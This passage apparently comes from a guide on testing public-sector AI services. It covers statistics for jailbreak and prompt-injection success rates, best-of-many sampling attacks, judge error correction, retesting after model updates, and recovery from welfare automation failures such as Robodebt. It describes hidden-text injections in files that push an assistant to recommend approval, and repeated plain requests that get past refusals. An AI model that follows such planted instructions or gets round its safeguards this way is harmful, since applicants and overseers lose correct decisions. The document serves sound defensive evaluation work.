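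The two Brazilian notes differ on human review. CIJMG expects that staff will neutralise any injection that gets past the filters if they read the AI's text critically and check all of it. CNJ thinks review can become a formality in busy offices unless staff can see the sources, the logs and any suspicious passages. CNJ's view is more convincing, because a caseworker can read a summary carefully and still not discover that it omits the savings. Comparing every summary with the full file would catch more, but at ten minutes each, 200,000 files a year would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of about 20 full-time staff.

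CIJMG also suggests using a second model to check the first, but the rerun attacks in the competition show that the same text can fool both.

There is little measured evidence on how well these protections work. Meta trained one of the 13 models in the competition, SecAlign 70B, to resist prompt injection. The researchers still collected 217 successful attacks on it for their reruns, compared with 44 on Claude Opus 4.5. They took at most nine per scenario from each model. Letting a model reason before it answers may help slightly. The rerun attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

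The housing office can measure how well each protection works by repeating the paired test with it switched on and off. Setting aside hidden text might reduce the net effect from 18 files to one when the instruction is in white letters, but leave it at 17 when the instruction is in small print, so the office would still need to take away the assistant's power to recommend approval.

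## Estimating failure rates from test results

A test produces counts, such as 508 blocked jailbreak attempts or 18 extra approvals among 300 doctored files. An agency deciding whether to open a service needs to know how often it will fail next year, when people other than the testers attack it. Estimating that rate from the counts takes little arithmetic, but it depends on assumptions about who made the attempts and who counted them, and a wrong assumption can change the estimate more than tenfold.

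### When every attack fails

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that it withstands all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that the Government Digital Service counted in its pilots, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/508, or 0.59%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of blocking all 508 would have been less than 5%. The true rate could be much lower. If one attempt had succeeded, the bound would be about 4.7/508, or 0.93%.

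Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this bound in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tests, which many benchmarks can supply. Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. A clean run of 520 tests would happen 59% of the time if the failure rate were 0.1% and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%, so it is very weak evidence that an update has halved the rate. By Kaur's formula, an agency would need about 4,600 clean tests to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate.

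Showing that the most serious failures are rare enough takes an impractical number of tests. If the invented housing service can tolerate at most one leaked address in 100,000 conversations, it needs about 300,000 tests without a leak to show that it meets the standard. Removing the chatbot's access to addresses would be cheaper and more convincing.

### What the 508 attempts leave out

The 0.59% bound assumes that the 508 attempts would include any successful ones. If the count came from the input guardrail that *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes, it would leave out any attack the guardrail failed to detect, so it would show no successful attacks however many got through.

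Reviewers could look for missing successes by reading a random sample of the questions that nobody flagged. The two pilots received 26,508 questions, which leaves 26,000 unflagged. If reviewers read 1,000 of these with their answers and found no successful jailbreaks, the same rule would put the share of successes at no more than 0.3%, or 78 questions. Adding 78 successes to the 508 blocked attempts gives an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate, more than 20 times as high as 0.59%. Reading 10,000 and again finding none would bring the bound below 2%. The Government Digital Service reviews conversation logs systematically, which may have caught some successful jailbreaks, but a review supports a bound only if someone records how many conversations it covered and how staff chose them.

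The attempts are also probably not independent, because people who try to jailbreak a chatbot often send several versions of the same trick. Suppose the 508 attempts came from 100 people, and each person's attempts would either all have succeeded or all have failed. The pilots would then amount to 100 trials, with a bound of 3%. The effective number of trials is probably between 100 and 508. To estimate it, the team needs a log of which attempts came from the same person or used the same method.

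The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the pilot, most of whom were members of the public rather than experts. Casual users of the invented housing chatbot might succeed 0.1% of the time and experts 25%. If experts make 100 of next year's 2,000 attempts, the office should then expect about 27 successes, 25 of them by experts. Applying the 0.59% bound to all 2,000 attempts would suggest at most 12.

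### One try and many tries

A failure rate that looks negligible for one attempt can be high for a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Published attack success rates include both single-try and best-of-many rates. A single-try rate is the share of requests that succeed when the tester sends each one once. A best-of-many rate is the share that succeed at least once in a stated number of tries. Both are legitimate measures, but they can't be meaningfully compared with each other.

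Chouldechova and colleagues measured the difference between the single-try and best-of-49 rates by sending 100 plain harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models. For each request, they collected 49 responses under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased.

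The best-of-many rate can rise while the average stays the same if the successes are spread over more requests. Take ten requests with an average success rate of 20%. If two always succeed and the other eight never do, only 20% of the requests will succeed at least once in 49 tries. If all ten succeed a fifth of the time, almost 100% will. More randomness moved the models towards the second pattern by giving more requests a small chance of success.

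In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the smaller model 50 times each with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model in about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Repeating a plain request may therefore work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack, so anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new attack should also report the rate for repeating the plain request.

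Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaking methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in layers of science fiction. When the rewriting method could produce up to 25 responses and the fiction method only one, rewriting led by 32 percentage points on one model. When each could produce up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also changed the structure of the rewriting search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

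A tester can't get the best-of-many rate by putting the average single-try rate into the formula above, since requests differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how success chances vary across requests. They try each request n times, fit a curve called a beta distribution to the results, and predict the rate for a larger number of tries N:

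rate after N tries = 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The fitted number α measures how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks with more tries. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 70% should succeed within 1,000. Predictions from 100 tries differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points in tests on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. A simpler method was off by 12 points, mainly because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values apply only to the particular attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a housing office would have to fit its own.

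The office should base the number of attempts on its service's limits. If the hypothetical chatbot accepts 20 messages a day from each account, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of succeeding per message has about a 2% chance of succeeding in a day and needs 50 days to make 1,000 attempts. An attacker with 50 accounts could make them in one day, so the test should check whether one person can open that many.

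### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these rates depend on how a judge decides which responses are failures. Nguyen and colleagues used three automated judges to score attacks written in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which gave a success rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

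Such mistakes become more likely with repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. After one try each, none of the judges counted any as successes. After 100 tries each, the phrase-matching judge counted all 50 as successes and the language-model judge counted 25. The count of 25 is more believable, but it needs human checking too, because some of the responses were incoherent.

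If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the rate. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The judge's flags consist of real failures it caught and acceptable responses it got wrong:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

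true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 14% of the invented chatbot's answers, the corrected rate is 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%.

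The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows how the correction can expose a problem. Its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones when Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, so its sensitivity was 83.6% and its specificity 62.1%. Under attack, it flagged 18.65% of responses across the benchmark. The corrected rate is

(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

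A negative failure rate is impossible. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if every one were safe. The judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than about 19% of the safe responses to the benchmark's attacks and fewer than about 11% of the safe responses to its plain requests.

The likely explanation is that the human-labelled responses differed from the benchmark's. Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on 859 responses to 15 requests, using 10 attacks and 12 systems, whereas the benchmark used 264 requests and eight systems. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and one person labelled the rest. The labelled set may have contained more borderline answers, or more answers from systems whose style led to judging errors. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise, and argue that comparing systems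 under the same judge removes part of the error.

That argument works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on everything being compared. Errors then shrink a resilience gap without reversing it, because the observed gap equals the true gap times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Otherwise, errors can create a gap where none exists. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 12% of safe answers to disguised ones would show a gap of 7 percentage points for a chatbot that never fails. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example in which two systems both fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each but makes a different mix of mistakes, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

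Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's, where guessing would give 1. A comparison on those questions that applied one set of error rates to both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before comparing the models.

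Measuring even a good judge's accuracy takes many human labels. If a team estimates the 95% specificity in the housing example from 200 acceptable answers, the real value could easily be 92% or 98%, which would make the corrected failure rate 7% or 14% respectively. The correction is useless if the judge performs close to chance, because the denominator approaches zero.

Fiedler found that a different method gave steadier estimates. It starts with the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the share of all responses that the judge flagged as failures and the share it flagged in that sample. If people found failures in 11% of the sample, and the judge flagged 16% of the sample but 14% of all responses, the simplest version gives 11 + 14 − 16, or 9%. The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the responses under test. Sampling this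 way would also have avoided the mismatch in the MLCommons figures.

### An interval for the resilience gap

Attack tests often turn a few requests into thousands of responses. If ten attacks disguise the same request, their results tend to agree, because some requests are easy for a model to detect in any disguise. Treating each response as an independent trial therefore makes the estimated failure rate look more certain than it is.

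Suppose the housing team writes 100 improper requests. It sends each one plainly ten times and once with each of ten attacks, for 2,000 responses in all, with these invented results:

- The chatbot always refuses 60 of the requests.
- It always complies with 10 of them.
- It refuses 10 when they are plain but complies under every attack.
- It refuses 20 when they are plain but complies under five of the ten attacks.

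The chatbot gives unacceptable responses to 10% of the plain messages and 30% of the disguised ones, a resilience gap of 20 points. To find the margin of error, the team calculates a separate gap for each request, which is 0 for 70 requests, 1 for 10 and 0.5 for 20. The 95% interval is then

average gap ± 1.96 × s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the separate gaps (0.33) and m is the number of requests (100). Two other calculations look reasonable but give different answers.

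| Calculation | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Treat all 2,000 responses as separate trials | 16.6 to 23.4 |
| Group responses by request, but treat plain and disguised versions as unrelated | 10.2 to 29.8 |
| Group responses by request and compare each request with itself | 13.5 to 26.5 |

Grouping the results by request widens the interval because there are only 100 requests, but pairing narrows it because a request that always works raises both rates without changing the gap between them. Adding more attacks on the same requests would do little to narrow the interval, and halving its width would take about 400 requests.

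For less tidy data, the team can use a bootstrap. The team draws 100 requests at random from its own 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the responses to each request together, and then calculates the gap. It does this 10,000 times and uses the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) uses this method for tests on simulated firms, resampling firms and keeping each firm's results together. If a judge marked the responses, the team should also redraw the human-labelled sample each time and recalculate the correction, so that the interval includes uncertainty about the judge.

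The MLCommons benchmark has 24 requests for each hazard. If those requests varied as much as the invented ones, the margin for a single hazard would be about 13 points either way. The benchmark's gaps were 15.11 points for violent crimes and 14.20 for indiscriminate weapons, a difference that would then be too small to distinguish from chance. A claim about models in general would need an even wider interval, because the benchmark tested only eight models and their gaps varied widely.

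The right interval therefore depends on what the agency wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance called AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A public service nearly always needs to estimate generalized accuracy, because applicants will ask questions that weren't in the test.

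NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data. They also separate two kinds of inconsistency. One chatbot might always fail the same 17% of questions, while another fails each question 17% of the time. The first chatbot needs better guidance on the topics it fails on. Asking the second chatbot again might produce a correct answer, but the user wouldn't know which answer to believe.

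The choice of statistical method can affect how strong a finding looks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the evidence for a difference in correctness between human and AI reviewers of scientific papers was borderline in a paired analysis (p = 0.046) and very strong in a mixed model (p < 0.001). Test teams should choose the method before they see the results.

A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI, and took comments until 31 March 2026. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covered.

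### Whether results apply to new attackers

The calculations so far treat attacks as random draws from a fixed pool. But real attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence, and researchers disagree about whether a failure rate measured on past attacks can apply to them at all.

The sceptics can cite many broken defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that seemed robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Suppose 10,000 attempts with every known method fail, and a month later somebody publishes a trick that always works. The 0.03% bound on the failure rate was correct only for the old methods, and more attempts with those methods would not have revealed the new trick.

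*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that some harmful prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules of a certain kind leaves some truths unprovable. The claim is plausible in practice, but the proof doesn't establish it. The proof shows that a statement about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt is unprovable, but a guardrail can block the prompt without determining whether that statement is true. For example, a guardrail that blocked every message would block every harmful prompt, though it would also make the chatbot unusable.

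Even if such a prompt always exists, finding it might take ten minutes or ten years, and an agency needs to measure how long it takes. Vassilev accepts that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

Kaur answers the sceptics by counting a whole attack campaign, rather than a single prompt, as one trial. How much testers learn from the result depends on how much more often the campaign succeeds against unsafe systems than against safe ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Testers would learn nothing from that failure if the campaign broke 90% of both. These figures are illustrative. To measure real ones, testers would need systems they already know to be safe or unsafe.

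Some patterns also persist when the attackers or methods change. In the prompt-injection competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks tended to transfer from robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse, so a ranking of models may stay accurate for longer than the failure rates it is based on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one setting in which several rounds of adaptive attack did no better than repeating the first round, so the formula for repeated attempts might have described those attackers fairly well. This result is unlikely to hold everywhere, since adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones in the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

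No test can give a failure rate against attackers in general, as the sceptics say, but a test can support a claim about people with stated skills, knowledge and time who attack a stated version of the system. For that claim, the testers should count attackers, not prompts. If ten expert teams each attack the invented chatbot for a week and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next similar team's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If two experts work separately and both fail, the bound is 78%, even if they sent thousands of prompts.

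### When a result expires

A supplier's update can make a test result out of date even if the attackers stay the same. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, the success rate of automated attacks fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a minor update of Fable 5. With that update, the success rate of attacks that consisted of one persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. An agency that tested Fable 5 and accepted the update without retesting would have relied on an overall success rate about a third of the updated model's.

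*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security events and notes that instructions, reference documents, tools and users' behaviour also change. In the invented housing service, each change would affect different results.

| Change | Results that expire |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All failure rates for components that use it |
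| The office edits the chatbot's instructions or guardrails | Jailbreak rates, wrongful refusals and ordinary accuracy |
| An editor changes a guidance page | Accuracy on questions that depend on that page |
| The assistant gains permission to change records | Estimates of the harm from prompt injection |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | Bounds for attackers who could now use it |
| The team replaces its judge | Comparisons with earlier results, until the new judge has marked the old responses |

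The team can quickly check an update by rerunning the same attacks on the old and new versions and counting only those whose outcome changed. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 30 that used to fail now succeed and 10 that used to succeed now fail. If the update had made no difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The team should treat the chatbot as weaker, even though the attacks' success rate rose by only two percentage points. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, so the team should group any that share a request.

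A rerun with no failures shows only that the new version still resists the old attacks. The team also needs to have some attackers test the new version without a list of attacks to follow, and to give every result an expiry date so that the service is retested even if it hasn't changed. An expiry period of six months might be reasonable for the document checker, where forgers have to learn new techniques, but too long for a public chatbot that anyone can attack with a prompt copied from a website.

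## Measuring detection, recovery and harm to the public

The failure rates discussed so far measure how often a service fails. The harm from a failure depends on how soon somebody notices it, how quickly the office stops making wrong decisions, and whether it finds and repays the people affected. A service that fails once a year but corrects every case within a week may do less harm than one that fails every five years and goes on failing for months.

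### Five measures

An office can describe any failure with the measures below, whether an attacker or a careless editor caused it. The figures come from an incident at the invented housing service, in which 11 decisions a day are wrong.

| Measure | What the office records | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the first wrong decision until someone responsible recognises the fault | 12 days |
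| Time to a safe fallback | Time from recognition until the faulty component stops affecting decisions | 3 days |
| Decisions affected | Wrong decisions made before the fallback began | About 164 |
| Time to correct each case | Time from a wrong decision until the person has the right one and any money owed | 61% corrected within 60 days |
| Share put right | People fully corrected, divided by all the people wronged | 90% |

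The last two can easily look better than they are. After 60 days the office has corrected 100 of the 164 cases, in an average of 20 days. That average leaves out the 64 families still waiting, so the office should report what share of all affected cases it has corrected by fixed dates. Suppose it eventually finds 150 of the 164 cases and corrects 148. It could claim to have corrected 99% of known cases, but it would have corrected only 90% of all affected cases. It can estimate how many people it has missed by rechecking a random sample of the cases it believes were unaffected.

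### How soon an audit notices

Suppose a fault corrupts 2% of the housing service's decisions. With 200,000 applications a year, the service makes about 548 decisions a day, so in 30 days it makes some 329 wrong ones. Auditors recheck 20 randomly chosen cases a day. On average,

days until auditors find the first wrong decision = 1 / (20 × 0.02 × r)

where r is the share of wrong decisions that they recognise when they see them. If they recognise every error, the average is 2.5 days, and if they recognise half, it is 5. Some audits will be unlucky. At half recognition, there is a 13% chance that the auditors will have found nothing after ten days.

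The value of r depends mostly on what the auditors look at. If the fault is a wrong income limit on a guidance page and the auditors check cases against the same page, r is zero and the audit will never find the fault. Auditors need the applicant's original documents and a copy of the rules from a source the AI tools don't use.

One wrong decision also doesn't show that the system has a fault, because every office makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose 1% of decisions were already wrong and the fault raises this to 3%. In a month of 600 audited cases, auditors who catch every error would expect to find 6 normally and 18 with the fault. If the office investigates whenever it finds 12 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and catch the fault about 95% of the time. This takes a month, compared with 2.5 days to find one wrong decision. Auditors can shorten it by looking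 for a common cause as soon as they find two similar errors.

Complaints and appeals cost less to monitor, but many wronged people never appeal. They may not understand the decision or may assume the office is right.

### How long three public failures lasted

The best-documented evidence on detection and recovery comes from welfare scandals in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. These were failures of automation and administration rather than attacks, and not all of the systems used machine learning. The cases show how long an agency can go on making wrong decisions, but not how often attacks succeed.

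From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MIDAS system issued fraud findings on unemployment claims without a human decision. The state then rechecked 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, finishing in August 2017. According to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, so measuring the problem by appeals alone would have missed most of it.

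The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but it had begun to rise in June 2013, before MIDAS started, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A manager could easily have blamed the growth on causes that predated MIDAS. To make appeals useful as a warning, an agency has to count them separately for each system and type of decision.

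A reversal didn't always mean the state owed the person benefits. The agency said that in most cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The distinction matters because a fraud finding brought penalties as well as repayment.

The dates in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) show how long individual corrections took. On 3 December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It didn't declare its findings void until 30 September, 301 days after the accusation. Teddy Broe waited 477 days for a correction. He said he hadn't seen the agency's notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

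Bauserman sued in September 2015. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Just over 3,000 people were to share it, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The share of wrongly accused people whose cases were put right is therefore about 8% if that means compensation from the settlement, and far higher if it means a reversed finding. An office should choose its definition before an incident, when it has no reason to prefer the one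 that makes it look better.

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover welfare overpayments. The government took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, and to have hidden income in the 13 without work. The government demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

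Lawyers had identified the fault in Robodebt before the scheme started. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". The pilot began in April 2015, and the government didn't stop using averaging as the only basis for a debt until November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Better fault detection would have changed little, because the department had received the legal advice five years before the government stopped the practice.

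An outside check also failed. After heavy public criticism, the government paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the government resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Auditors who see only the documents an agency selects can be confident in a wrong conclusion, so they need direct access to its case files and legal advice.

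The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that payments were due before the end of 2026, which is about seven years after the averaging stopped. SBS News also reports that victims went without food and that some people died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

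The Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often a full year's worth because of a small paperwork mistake. It also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for closer checks, whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The harsh repayment rule came from law and policy, and would have hurt families even without a model. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Compensation was still under way in 2025.

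The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials. An office can test both by timing how long a caseworker's warning or a tribunal ruling takes to reach someone with the power to stop the system. The commission also recommended that staff not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. Such a rule limits the harm done before an error is found, though it doesn't speed up detection. It would have let Bauserman keep his tax refund while the agency considered his appeal.

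### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Many agencies count on a caseworker to catch wrong recommendations before they reach the public. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 85% of the findings that didn't involve an investigator and 44% of those that did, which is still a very high error rate for a safeguard. The difference offers some evidence that human review helps, but the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received the stronger cases.

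The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account of the same review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain this. It gives reasons for 6,872 reversals, all in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Staff who started from the averaged figures had little chance of noticing that the person had been out of work in the weeks covered by the claim.

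Experiments suggest that people also miss errors when they have good evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped less, but it still fell from 82% to 46%.

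Benefit decisions may be different. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. The civil servants showed no such pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal shortly before the experiment had made them wary. Both papers predate today's assistants, which can justify a wrong recommendation in fluent prose, so an office can't assume that its caseworkers would perform as the participants did.

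The housing office could test the assistant on 1,000 invented applications with known answers. Suppose the assistant gets 50 wrong, and caseworkers who see its recommendations correct 20 of those mistakes but overturn 10 recommendations that were right. That leaves 40 wrong decisions. If similar caseworkers without the assistant make only 30 mistakes, human review has reduced the assistant's errors, but the service is still less accurate than it was before the assistant was introduced.

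Staff should see wrong recommendations about as often as they do in daily work. If every third recommendation is wrong, they will soon become suspicious, but after 200 correct ones in a row they may stop reading. The team should also give them the usual time per case.

### Rehearsing a recovery

An office can measure its recovery before a real failure by planting a fault in a test copy of the service. The managers approve the exercise in advance, but the staff who take part don't know what the fault is or when it will appear. For the housing service it might run as follows:

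1. The team fills the copy with invented applications and records the correct decision for each. It confirms that the copy can't pay anyone, send letters or feed the archive that trains the fraud score.
2. At a time known only to the exercise leader, someone lowers the income limit in the guidance that the caseworkers' assistant uses. The leader notes which decisions this makes wrong.
3. Staff process applications as usual. Observers record who first notices something odd, whom that person tells and when a manager accepts that there is a fault. If nobody notices by a set deadline, the leader records a failure to detect and reveals the fault so that the rest of the exercise can go ahead.
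4. The manager orders the fallback, in which caseworkers decide without the assistant. The team times how long the change takes and checks that no component still receives the assistant's output.
5. Technical staff restore clean guidance from a backup and rerun a set of cases with known answers before they switch the assistant back on.
6. Another group, which hasn't seen the leader's list, uses the logs to trace every affected case.
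7. Caseworkers correct a sample of those cases from start to finish, including the letter and the payment, inside the copy. The team times each one.

The third step often deserves the closest attention. If a junior caseworker notices the wrong limit on the first day and a manager does not act until the ninth, the office needs a better way to pass warnings to managers, and more monitoring software would waste money.

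A fallback is safe only if the office can sustain it. At half an hour per application, 548 decisions a day would occupy about 37 caseworkers full time. With 20 caseworkers, the office could decide 300 applications a day, and the backlog would grow by 248 a day. After ten days, nearly 2,500 families would be waiting, some of them close to eviction. The exercise should run long enough to show the backlog, and the office should decide beforehand whose applications go first.

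Restoring data can fail in a similar way. If the office keeps backups for 30 days and the fault is 40 days old, every backup contains it. The time to detection has to be shorter than the time the office keeps its backups, or the office must keep some copies for longer.

Tracing can miss wrong decisions and flag correct ones, so it has two error rates. Suppose the planted fault caused 329 wrong decisions, and the tracing group lists 400 cases, including 290 of the 329. The group has missed 39 families and would reopen 110 cases unnecessarily. The missed families matter more, since an unnecessary check only takes some staff time and may mean a worrying letter. Tracing works much better if the log shows which versions of the guidance, model and instructions were used for each decision. Without that record, the office may have to recheck everyone who applied while the fault was active.

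The team should repeat the exercise with other faults. Anyone who knows the rules can spot a wrong income limit, but no single file would reveal a fraud score that ranks one landlord's tenants too high. An exercise using the faulty score will probably take longer and may fail altogether, and the office should find that out before it relies on the score.

### Who bears the errors

The service's overall accuracy is 98% whether its 329 wrong decisions in a month are spread across all applicants or all fall on self-employed applicants. If 4% of applicants are self-employed, the service decides about 658 of their cases in that month, and it gets half of those wrong if all the errors fall on them.

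An audit can look for this. If the office chose 20 cases at random each day, fewer than one on average would come from a self-employed person. If it reserved five of the 20 for self-employed people, auditors would have a 97% chance of finding an error on the first day, assuming they recognise every error. The office doesn't know in advance which group a fault will affect, so it can rotate the reserved cases among groups with unusual incomes, documents or languages. This oversamples some groups, so the office has to weight the results before calculating an overall error rate.

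Real data can show the same contrast between a fair average and unfair parts. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 entries from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shares of candidates who reached a shortlist were less even:

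| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

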